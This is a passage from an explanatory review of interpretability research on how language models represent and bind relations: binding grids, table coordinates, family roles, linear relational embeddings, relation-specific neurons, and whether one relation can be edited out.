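To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy. If the text says that Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the prompt asks which city goes with Jose as Perm goes with Sean. The prompt never names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the example. The researchers avoided direct questions because the model could answer those by matching words in the question to words in the text.

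Their first intervention moves an attribute across the grid. They chose 10,000 target points and pushed the activation at "Berlin" towards each point p:

h* = h + α Wᵀ(p − Wh)

Here α sets the size of the push, and Wᵀ turns the change in coordinates back into a change in the activation. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest inside Berlin's cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away from it. Some cells were missing from the maps, apparently because they overlap in only two dimensions. The appendix gives α as −0.4, which would push the activation away from the target if the equation is taken literally, so the sign may be a mistake.

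The second intervention disturbs the attributes' coordinates without aiming for any particular cell. The control adds the same coordinates along random directions:

along the grid: h* = h + α Wᵀ(Wh)

control: h* = h + α Wᵀ_rand(Wh)

Accuracy dropped sharply as the disturbance along the grid grew, but barely changed when the disturbance was along the random directions. This shows that the grid matters for these questions. However, random directions are a weak control, because most directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have little to do with the task.

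The third intervention steers one index by a single step. The researchers averaged the difference in coordinates between tokens with index j + 1 and tokens with index j, then added it to a token with index j:

s = average of (Whⱼ₊₁ − Whⱼ)

h* = h + α Wᵀs

Suppose a table was made in Australia, and a brush was made in China and designed in France. If asked which country goes with the brush as Australia goes with the table, the model should answer China. Raising the relation index at "Australia" in the question should change the answer to France. Raising the entity index at "brush" should change it to the country where the third product was made. In all five domains and both models, steering lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer expected after steering. Steering either index at the last token of the prompt had the same effect.

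A small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, seems to carry these coordinates to the last token. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their averages, and much less when they did this to random heads.

### Order or meaning?

The relation axis could encode either the order in which relations appear or their meaning. Anyone editing the model needs to know which, because a direction for "the second relation in this text" would not pick out *lives in* when another text mentions the home first.

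Several tests show that the axis is more than a count of words or attributes. Dai and colleagues shuffled or removed some of the second and third entities' attributes while keeping the original labels. A projection trained on the changed texts still predicted the indices in the original ones with an R² (the share of variation in the labels that a prediction explains) of around 0.8, and the reverse also worked. Steering worked on the changed texts too. The researchers also wrote 13 text patterns in which different entities have different subsets of the four relations. They fitted a projection to each pattern, and R² stayed near 0.95.

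These tests don't separate order from meaning, though. In the paper's examples, the relations in each domain appear in a fixed order, so in the city texts the birthplace is always relation 1 and the disliked city is relation 4. Shuffling the later entities doesn't change this, because the first entity sets the order. A better test would introduce the birthplace first in some texts and last in others.

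Another experiment suggests that meaning does play a part. In one text, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. When the researchers projected the jobs with a matrix learned from the main texts, the first two were similar to each other, and so were the last two. In other versions, the meaning changed after the first or third job, and the groups changed to match. Order alone can't explain this, since the jobs were numbered one to four in every version.

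Relations with similar meanings therefore lie close together, which could make it hard to move one without affecting others. For *works as* and *serves as*, this overlap might be desirable, because someone removing Bob's job probably wants both wordings gone. It would be a problem for relations that are similar but distinct, such as *was born in* and *grew up in*.

The grid also isn't in quite the same place in every domain. When the researchers used a projection from one domain to predict the indices in another, R² typically fell to between 0.45 and 0.8, as Dai and colleagues report in a shorter version of the paper. They could improve this by shifting the activations first. For each cell, the shift from domain 2 to domain 1 is

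Δ = average of (h in domain 1 − h in domain 2)

Dai and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the domains share a common structure. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they calculated a separate shift for each cell. Adding a cell's shift moves the average of its activations to that cell's average in domain 1, where the projection already works. Anyone editing the activations would also have to know an attribute's cell before choosing its shift. Dai and colleagues found that the shift alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the unshifted activations did, and they acknowledge that it may contain information about the index. Using one shift for the whole domain would be a fairer test.

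### Rows and columns in written tables

Similar coordinates appear when the text is an actual table. *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models tables with vertical bars between the columns and asked for the value in a named row and column. If each row is an entity and each column a relation, this is the same task as in the stories. In Qwen3-4B, probes at the cells predicted the column number with an R² of 0.954 and the row number with an R² of 0.809. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also describes separate groups of features for row and column numbers.

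Zhang and colleagues averaged the difference between the vectors for neighbouring column headers. Adding k times this average moved the model's focus k columns along. Combining a one-column shift with a three-column shift worked about as well as a direct four-column shift.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model finds a table's row by its name but the column mainly by counting the bars between columns. Switching off 20 attention heads that link the row name in the question to the same name in the table cut accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%. Switching off the 20 corresponding heads for column names lowered accuracy by only 6.6 percentage points, less than switching off 20 random heads did. In a table, then, the position of a relation's column may matter more than the relation's name.

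Here too, editing a coordinate where it is readable may not work. Zhang and colleagues patched the heads whose outputs best predicted the column number at the cells, and this had almost no effect (0.025 on a scale where 1 means full control of the answer). Patching heads chosen the same way at the vertical bars scored 0.958. The model apparently works out the column number at the bars and then copies it to the cells. Ordinary prose has no such bars, and Dai and colleagues did not investigate how the model produces the coordinates they read at the attributes.

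### Roles that don't depend on names

Family relations provide a different kind of evidence because the same person can appear in several of them. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) used short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". It tested 11 open models on 14 kinds of relation, including family ties, age comparisons and biological interactions.

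In one experiment, researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a text in which Eve is Daisy's daughter. If the activations at "Eve" stored the attribute "has mother Daisy", the model should still name Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead it named Alice. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second statement still contained the activations for "Beth". The model had evidently put Eve into Beth's role in the whole family, and that role didn't depend on anyone's name.

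Qin and colleagues then estimated the difference between two roles by subtracting a name's activations in one role from the same name's activations in the other. Adding this difference to one person's activations and subtracting it from another's usually made the model answer as if the two had swapped roles. This matches the additive form that Feng and Steinhardt proposed for binding IDs, with a role in place of the ID.

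The researchers also tested whether the model computes indirect relations in advance. In the text above, Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If the first statement is "Alice has mother Beth" instead, Carol is Alice's sister. The researchers took the second statement's activations from this altered version and inserted them into the original. The models mostly still answered that Carol was a granddaughter, so they must have combined the two links when the question was asked. This should make removal easier, because changing one link should also change the facts that follow from it. In some cases, mainly with family relations, the answers shifted towards the altered version. There, some trace of an edited relation could remain in the activations for later text.

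A model can still handle the two directions of a single relation separately. Qin and colleagues found one small set of attention keys and values that leads from a name to its role, and another that leads from the role back to its name. In the second set, they replaced Alice's values with Daisy's. The model then named Daisy as Beth's mother, but it still named Beth as Alice's daughter. An editor who asked only who Beth's mother was would think the relation between Alice and Beth was gone. The edit also changes the name attached to Alice's role, so it should affect other questions whose answer is Alice, not just those about motherhood.

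### What the grid would let an editor remove

The separate axes in the stories suggest a way to remove one relation. Suppose Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. An editor could keep Berlin's entity coordinate fixed and move its relation coordinate past the last column. Berlin would still be bound to Jose, but not by any relation in the text. Moving it in the other direction would be riskier, because Berlin could land in the same cell as Austin.

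Nobody has tested this edit. Dai and colleagues come closest when they move "Berlin" across the grid, but they record only the score for Berlin. Neither the paper nor its appendices measure how any intervention affects the entity's other attributes. Testing this would require moving Berlin and then asking the model where Jose was born and which cities he loves and dislikes.

Steering by one step doesn't fill this gap. It changes tokens in the question or the last token of the prompt, so the model can look up a different relation for the same entity. The facts in the text stay as they were, and Jose's home is still available for the next question.

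Tang and colleagues edited a tag in CodeLlama-13B that marks an object as present in a box. In texts without instructions to move objects, the edit always had the intended effect on the target object, but it often had the side effect of altering the box's original contents.

The analogy questions also call for caution because they require the model to infer the relation from an example, whereas a direct question names it. Dai and colleagues say that models may also use surface cues or statistical regularities to bind attributes, and they did not study how these interact with the grid. An edit could therefore stop the model from completing the analogy but leave it able to say where Jose lives.

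Their texts also give each attribute exactly one cell, but if a brush is "designed and made in Italy", the word "Italy" belongs in two. This resembles the sentences that Bogdan and Lindsey found difficult for most open models, in which one word has two links. It isn't clear where such a word would lie on the grid, or whether an editor could remove *designed in* and keep *made in*.

The grid seems useful for reading bindings. In texts that contradict gender stereotypes about jobs, it identified the right person 94% of the time, compared with about 83% for propositional probes. The comparison favours the grid somewhat, because Dai and colleagues trained their projection on the same sentence template. They also tested the projection on real documents annotated with relations, and it recovered the indices better in documents that resembled its training examples.

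## Can a stored relation be written as a linear map?

Binding IDs and grid coordinates link things a model has just read. For some stored relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, a matrix and a constant vector can replace most of the computation the model uses to recall the answer. Researchers can also apply the matrix in reverse to change the model's answer.

### How a model recalls a stored fact

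The usual account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right answer is Apple. They describe three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, mainly the MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. This is called enrichment.
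2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector and write it to the last token.

The researchers blocked the last token's attention to different words to find the order of these steps. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and had the largest effect in earlier layers.

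Researchers converted a subject's vector into a ranking of words to see what it contains. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive MLP layers early in the model cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

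The extraction step does more than copy the most prominent word from the subject's vector. When an attention layer ranked the right answer first in its output, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head linked the subject to the answer. Attention heads therefore seem to store some facts too, so searching only the MLP layers can miss a fact.

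Later work supports the second step but complicates the third. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) found vectors at the last token that carry only the relation, and Wang could transplant them into prompts about other subjects. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that extraction is less selective than the three steps suggest. Some heads promote attributes of the subject even when the prompt is about a different relation. Others promote many possible answers to the relation about equally. If the prompt is about which country Paris is in, one group might promote France and French while the other promotes France and Italy. France would score highest because both groups promote it, and an edit that blocked only one group might not change the answer.

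### Relations as matrices

If a subject's vector already contains its attributes, a relation could be a fixed operation that reads out one of them. This idea is older than today's language models. In 2000 and 2001, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, which represents each entity as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the subject's vector a by the relation's matrix R should give roughly the object's vector b:

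R a ≈ b

Paccanaro and Hinton trained a system on family trees that represents each relation as a matrix. For example, one matrix should take any person's vector to the vector of that person's father. They built this structure into their system, but nothing in a transformer's design requires it. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether transformers still learn something similar.

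### Estimating the map

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis" in an early or middle layer of the model. Let o be the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s through many nonlinear layers, and we call this computation F.

Near any one subject s₀, a linear formula approximates F:

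F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. An approximation like this normally works only close to s₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged it over eight subjects and tested whether it also worked for others:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

This requires no training, because the derivatives come from the model itself. To encourage the model to answer in the right form, they put the other seven examples in the prompt when they computed each Jacobian. The result is a linear relational embedding (LRE):

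o ≈ βWs + b

The constant β is needed because W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors, which makes the size of a change hard to estimate from derivatives. The actual change was about 2.5 times as large as W implied for the sport an athlete plays, and about 4.3 times as large for the birthplace a name suggests. Hernandez and colleagues used a single value of β for each model. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the map's top word matches the model's own. In GPT-J, setting β to 2.25 instead of 1 raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%.

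Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain the role of β with a slightly different version of the formula, in which β also scales part of b:

o ≈ average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term is the same for every subject, while the second depends on how the subject differs from the examples. If β is too small, the first term dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

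Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with three simpler methods: adding a constant vector to s, decoding s directly, and fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. The LRE was more faithful than all three across factual, commonsense and linguistic relations, as well as stereotypes such as the gender of an occupation. It did much worse when they applied it to the subject's vector before the first layer, which suggests that the map depends on the enrichment step.

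### Running the map backwards

To test whether the model's answers depend on what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues used the map to edit the subject. Suppose the model should answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The researchers take the output vector o′ from a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and calculate the change in the subject's vector that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the vector for Miles Davis and let the model continue. The causality score is how often the model's top answer changes to the intended one. Strictly, the formula should also divide by β, but they left β out because larger edits worked better.

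A small example shows what this edit does to the rest of the subject. Suppose each city's vector has only two numbers, with Paris at (1, 2) and Rome at (3, 1). For the relation *country*, let β = 1 and

W = [[2, 0], [0, 0.1]], b = (1, 1)

Paris maps to (3, 1.2) and Rome to (7, 1.1). Suppose the model outputs "France" when the first number is near 3 and "Italy" when it is near 7.

Moving Paris to Italy requires changing the output by (4, −0.1). Inverting W divides the first number by 2 and the second by 0.1, so Δs is (2, −1). Adding this to Paris's vector gives (3, 1), which is Rome's vector. The model now gives the intended country, but only because the edit has given Paris the same vector as Rome, so the model's answers to all other questions about Paris will change too.

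The full inverse is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose the model isn't perfectly linear and its actual output for Rome is (7, 1.3). The edited vector then becomes (3, 3), because dividing by 0.1 turns an error of 0.2 into an error of 2.

Hernandez and colleagues avoid this with a low-rank pseudoinverse, which uses only the directions in which W has a strong effect. In the example, it changes only the first number, so Paris becomes (3, 2) and maps to (7, 1.2). The model still outputs "Italy". The edit would not affect a relation that depends only on the second number, but if *language* also depends on the first, the edit would change the language of Paris to Italian.

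In GPT-J, the pseudoinverse for the relation between a country and its capital used 68 directions out of 4,096. Hernandez and colleagues chose the number of directions for each relation to make the edits work as often as possible. They did not choose it to protect other facts, and whether it does depends on how much the relations overlap.

The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across all relations. For the relations examined layer by layer, their effect closely matched that of replacing the subject's vector with the other subject's, which is good evidence that the map captures how the model computes the answer. But replacing the whole vector changes every fact about the subject, so the match is only weak evidence that the edits change one relation alone.

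The sampled text from the edited models was fluent. After the edit, GPT-J continued the sentence about Miles Davis with "guitar live with his band". When the edit made Google the creator of Siri, the model then mentioned Google Maps. But the causality score measures only the edited relation, so we don't know whether the edit also changed the birthplace the model gives for Miles Davis.

### Which relations are linear?

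Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts. They scored the linear maps only on facts that the model got right. In GPT-J, 48% of the relations had a map that matched the model's output for more than 60% of subjects.

The table shows some of the best and worst relations. The last column is from Rohweder and colleagues, who repeated the faithfulness test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Their figures may be somewhat inflated, because they chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored.

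| Relation | Distinct answers in the data | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Successful edits, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% | Not tested |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Country to language | 14 | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% | 54% |
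| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

Linear maps can fail even on relations for which the model gives correct answers. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Linear maps tend to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer, so it might use several.

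For most relations, edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. For currency, edits succeeded 98% of the time, but the map predicted the answer only 58% of the time. An edit only has to push the subject's representation far enough towards another answer, so it can work even when the map describes the model poorly. A high causality score alone doesn't show that a relation is linear.

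Both scores also count only the first token of an answer, which can make a map look better than it is. In the data for *person to university*, 29 of the 69 universities have names that begin with "University". OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map could match that token without identifying a particular university. Rohweder and colleagues also found two relations where a faithfulness of 100% was meaningless, because the answers were years and the first token was just a space. When they corrected this, faithfulness fell to 74% for presidents' birth years and 79% for their election years.

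A map can also recover a fact that is missing from the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that contained the same falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence again. The right answer was the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the last mention of the subject, the right answer ranked first 54% of the time. As with the propositional probes for in-context facts, a wrong answer doesn't mean the model has lost the fact.

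### Common facts are more linear

The amount of training data about a relation helps predict whether it has a good linear map. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared data frequency with map quality in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training data is public. For each of 24 factual relations, they counted how often subjects and their objects appeared together in that data. For the OLMo models, they repeated the count at eight points during training.

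The number of joint appearances correlated with the causality score at 0.82, more strongly than the number of appearances of the subject (0.66) or object (0.59) alone. Average causality rose above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't seem to matter whether a relation reached this threshold early or late in training. With only three models, it is hard to tell how much the threshold depends on model size.

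Models can still learn rare facts without a good linear map. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. Edits with the map succeeded 44% of the time. The two rates were closer for most relations. In the final model, they differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

The link to frequency was weaker in OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between faithfulness and the number of documents containing both subject and object. Faithfulness correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with a score based on what the model associates with a subject before a relation is named. The two studies used different measures, and neither changed the training data to test whether frequency causes linearity.

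If the pattern holds, linear editing will work best for well-known facts, such as the capitals of countries. It may be least reliable for obscure facts, including private details about people who rarely appear in the training data. Someone might have a strong reason to remove those facts.

### When the matrix is enough

Hernandez and colleagues added a constant vector b that Paccanaro and Hinton's original formula didn't have. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested when b matters by comparing Ws alone with βWs + b in GPT-J. They used word pairs that cover word forms (such as singular and plural), word meanings, and facts.

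On 14 relations between word forms, the matrix alone matched the model 90% of the time, and the full map matched it 95% of the time. On the other relations, the figures were 40% and 61%. Adding only the constant to s failed for word forms, so the map's accuracy on them must come mostly from the matrix.

Xia and Kalita also found a clear difference in other languages, which they tested with Llama-7b. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19%, adding the constant to s scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%. Much of the colour map's success may therefore come from the constant, which is the same for every object. They didn't try to edit the model with these maps, so their results show only how well the maps predict its answers.

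### Layers, wordings and equivalent models

A relation can be linear in some layers and not in others. For athletes and their sports, Hernandez and colleagues found that the linear map worked well from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, then failed abruptly. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came straight after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that a token's vector first accumulates information about the subject and is later used to predict the next word. An editor who chose too late a layer might therefore have no accurate linear map to invert.

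The wording of the relation made little difference to these maps. Average faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87% across four ways of asking for a country's capital, and between 41% and 46% across three ways of asking for a person's occupation. These results measure how well the method worked with each wording, so they don't show that an edit made with one wording carries over to another.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tested different layers and wordings with a trained probe instead of Jacobians. The probe takes the vector for a sentence and predicts the probabilities the model would give to each answer to a question about that sentence. The four questions were about the sentence's language, its tense, whether it was true and whether it was subjective. These are properties of sentences rather than facts about entities, so the results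 may not apply to relations such as *country*.

For tense and truth, the probe closely matched the answers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For language, it scored 0.98 out of 1 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. Language and tense were readable in early layers, while truth and, in Llama, subjectivity were most readable in the middle layers. Whether the prompt asked for "True or False", "Valid or Invalid" or "Yes or No" made little difference in Llama but a substantial one in Gemma, especially in its early layers.

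The probe also found linear structure that LREs missed. In the middle layers, the LRE came close to the probe only for truth. But the probe was trained on thousands of sentences and the LRE was built from a handful, and the two methods used different prompts. So a failed LRE doesn't rule out a linear map.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if two models assign the same next-token probabilities after every possible text, a relation is linear in both or in neither. The main condition is that the linear structure lies in the parts of the models' internal vectors that affect those probabilities. Parts that have no effect on the output can differ freely between the models.

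The theorem applies to a model's final vectors, whereas LREs start from earlier layers. Real models also never assign exactly the same probabilities. Still, Hernandez and colleagues found that the relations with faithful maps in GPT-J also tended to have them in GPT-2 XL (a rank correlation of 0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.71).

Marconato and colleagues also define a form of steering that changes the most likely answer to one question without affecting the answers to others. They prove that relational linearity makes this possible under further conditions. In the two-number example, such steering would change the country of Paris without changing its language, which can't work if both maps use the same number.

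## Do these maps encode relations or shared properties?

A linear relational embedding is a researcher's approximation of what a model computes, so the model contains no matrix for *country* that an engineer could delete. But if each relation has its own map, the directions that the map depends on might belong to that relation alone, and erasing them would erase the relation. Erasing the directions of a shared map would damage every relation that uses it.

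### Applying one relation's map to another's subjects

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the maps are specific to their relations. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and scored the results against the true answers, not the model's own. If a map only finds the country of a city, it should not give Japan for sushi.

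Christ and colleagues began with GPT-J and the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation. They then built a set of 79 relations with more overlap in meaning. The maps from a landmark, a city or a language to its country worked on each other's subjects, and so did the maps for the opposites of nouns and adjectives. Maps from different groups scored close to zero on each other's subjects. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

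Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as country or gender, from many kinds of subject, but the evidence is better for some properties than for others. Three maps, for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait, scored about 0.65 when applied to each other's subjects. With only two possible answers, a map that always produced the same one might score about 0.5, so 0.65 is only weak evidence that the maps extract the right gender. Some overlaps also come from spelling. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "tallest" and "tall" can begin with the same token. The relations that Christ and colleagues had grouped under age had nothing in common.

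The maps also compress well. Each one is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so the 47 maps have about 788 million parameters in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a small network that takes a vector for the relation and produces its matrix:

W = Pₒ(Σₖ cₖTₖ)Pₛ

Pₛ reduces the subject's vector to a short list of numbers, and Pₒ expands the result to full size. The small matrices Tₖ are the same for every relation, and only the weights cₖ differ. If Pₛ and Pₒ each use 50 directions and there are eight weights, the network has about 462,000 parameters. All 47 relations then use the same 50 directions of the subject's vector.

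Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the original maps, which averaged 0.41. This comparison favors the networks, because they trained on the true answers while each original map came from eight examples. On facts held back from training, networks trained on the larger set averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. Shared properties also can't fully explain the compression, since the original 47 relations overlap little in meaning and still compress well.

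### Arithmetic as a counterexample

A map that only extracted a shared property, such as being a number, could not distinguish "plus 6" from "minus 3", because both relations give numbers. Applied to 13, the first should give 19 and the second should give 10. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations of this kind and held back a quarter of them from training. The network produced maps for the held-back relations that were right 96% of the time on average.

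The network needed meaningful relation vectors to do this. With random vectors, it could still memorise its training examples but did far worse on new pairs. So relations can have distinct maps that vary systematically, at least in arithmetic. With everyday relations, the network produced good maps only for unseen relations that were nearly interchangeable with ones it had seen.

The researchers trained the arithmetic maps on correct answers, so the maps show what can be extracted linearly from a number's vector, but GPT-J may do arithmetic in another way.

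### Predicting a map's quality without the relation

How well a map works may depend more on the subject than on the relation. Rohweder and colleagues developed a method called the entity lens, which estimates what a model associates with an entity before a question names any relation. To read Russia's associations, for example, they use the prompt "{} is known for" with other countries filled in, and calculate the Jacobian for each country. They then compute

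lens(e) = average of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

where sₑ is Russia's vector and the sᵢ are the other countries' vectors. The subtraction removes what Russia has in common with them, leaving associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". (A second version of the lens skips the subtraction and works about as well.)

The lens ranks every word in the vocabulary without being given the relation or any pairs of subjects and objects. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues recorded where the model's own answer ranked. In OLMo-3-7B, the typical answer ranked about 3rd for a city's country, 7th for a country's capital and 5,000th for a person's father. Across 28 relations, answers tended to rank higher when the relation's linear map was more faithful, with a correlation of 0.74.

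The correlation held under several controls. It rose slightly, to 0.76, when the researchers adjusted for how many subjects share each answer, and it stayed at about 0.76 when they adjusted for how common the answer's first token is. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries, gave values between 0.70 and 0.80.

The largest exceptions were relations with very many or very few possible answers. Maps for a person's father, a person's mother and a company's chief executive were even less faithful than the lens predicted. The map for the gender of a name was more faithful than predicted because there are only two possible answers, even though people are not "known for" their gender.

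The method's results also vary with the model and the prompt's format. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, putting a line break before the prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. For individual facts within a relation, the typical correlation was only 0.24, partly because the model sometimes represented the wrong entity. For example, the lens's top word for the actor Rolf Thommessen was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblowing work.

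### Swapping the parts of two maps

Rohweder and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on removal. The researchers took two relations with the same subjects, such as a country's capital and its largest city, and combined the constant b from one map with the matrix W from the other:

o ≈ βW₂s + b₁

They used 24 athletes and 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Australia. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation that supplied the constant.

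| Relation that supplied the constant | Its own matrix | The other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Country to largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Athlete to position | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Athlete to sport | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The constant seems to carry most of the information about the relation. One explanation is that the matrix raises the scores of words connected with Australia, including Sydney and Canberra, while the constant raises the scores of capitals in general. Canberra would then get the highest total. The two groups of attention heads in *Summing Up the Facts* combine in a similar way.

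The matrices aren't completely interchangeable. When the researchers used a matrix from a prompt about currency, the number of correct capitals fell from 12 to 6. They could test only two pairs of relations, and the country maps were right for only about half of the countries even before the swap. Still, someone who used the *capital* matrix to choose what to erase from Australia's vector would probably also damage the information about its largest city.

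### A subject as the sum of its attributes

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a subject's vector is a sum of the subject's attributes, and that an MLP picks out the one being asked about. A network could then store many attributes in one vector and still answer each question separately. In this theory, the MLP doesn't store individual facts.

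They prove that a transformer with one layer can work this way. In their construction, every attribute has a code made of 1s and −1s, and the subject's vector has a separate block for each relation. Paris might have France's code in block 1, the code for French in block 2 and Europe's code in block 3. The relation's vector contains only its number, j. Attention adds the two vectors, and the MLP then does the following:

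1. It calculates a penalty for each block, pₗ = 2|j − l|, where l is the block's number. The penalty is zero for the block that the question asks about and at least 2 for every other block.
2. It replaces each number v in the block with [v − pₗ]₊ − [−v − pₗ]₊, where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise.
3. It adds up the blocks.

With no penalty, step 2 returns v unchanged. With a penalty of 2 or more, both brackets are zero because v is either 1 or −1. If the question is about language, the MLP therefore outputs only the code for French.

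For N subjects and R relations, the vectors need 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions, which is 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that needed far fewer, memorising all 65,536 random facts with 128 dimensions. When they fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the networks needed at least 512 dimensions.

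The trained networks also behaved much as the theory predicts. When a network had enough dimensions, changing one attribute in a subject's vector usually changed the answer about that attribute and left the other answers the same. The researchers also invented a new set of facts and wrote them into the subjects' vectors without changing the MLP. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly with no further training, so its MLP can't have been a list of the old facts.

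Networks with 48 dimensions, which was too few, had an accuracy of 59%. Of their wrong answers, 84% were other attributes of the same subject, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Crowding therefore makes a network confuse the relations of one subject, and a clean removal of one relation has to avoid causing the same confusion.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, to predict the first token of an attribute from the subject's vector. On Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the probes' top choice was right 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested, while always giving the most common answer was right 14% to 18% of the time. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the models' layers. The attributes are therefore linearly readable, but the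 researchers didn't test whether the MLPs in these models select among them.

### Neurons for a relation

If later MLP layers select the attribute, some of their neurons should respond to the relation regardless of the subject. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such neurons in Llama-2 7B and 13B, using 12 relations and prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

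For each MLP neuron, they measured how well its average output separated prompts about one relation from prompts about the others. They kept the 3,000 best neurons for each relation, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model. Most were in the middle layers. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation, whose subjects hadn't appeared in the search.

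Switching off these neurons noticeably lowered accuracy on the relation in most cases, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. It usually also lowered accuracy when the researchers translated the questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese. This suggests that many of the neurons respond to meaning, and not only to the wording of the template that all the prompts for a relation share.

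The effect differed widely between relations. Switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy on stars and their constellations from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% after the researchers switched off 50,000 neurons. The models also tended to better retain facts that appear often in a large public text collection, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

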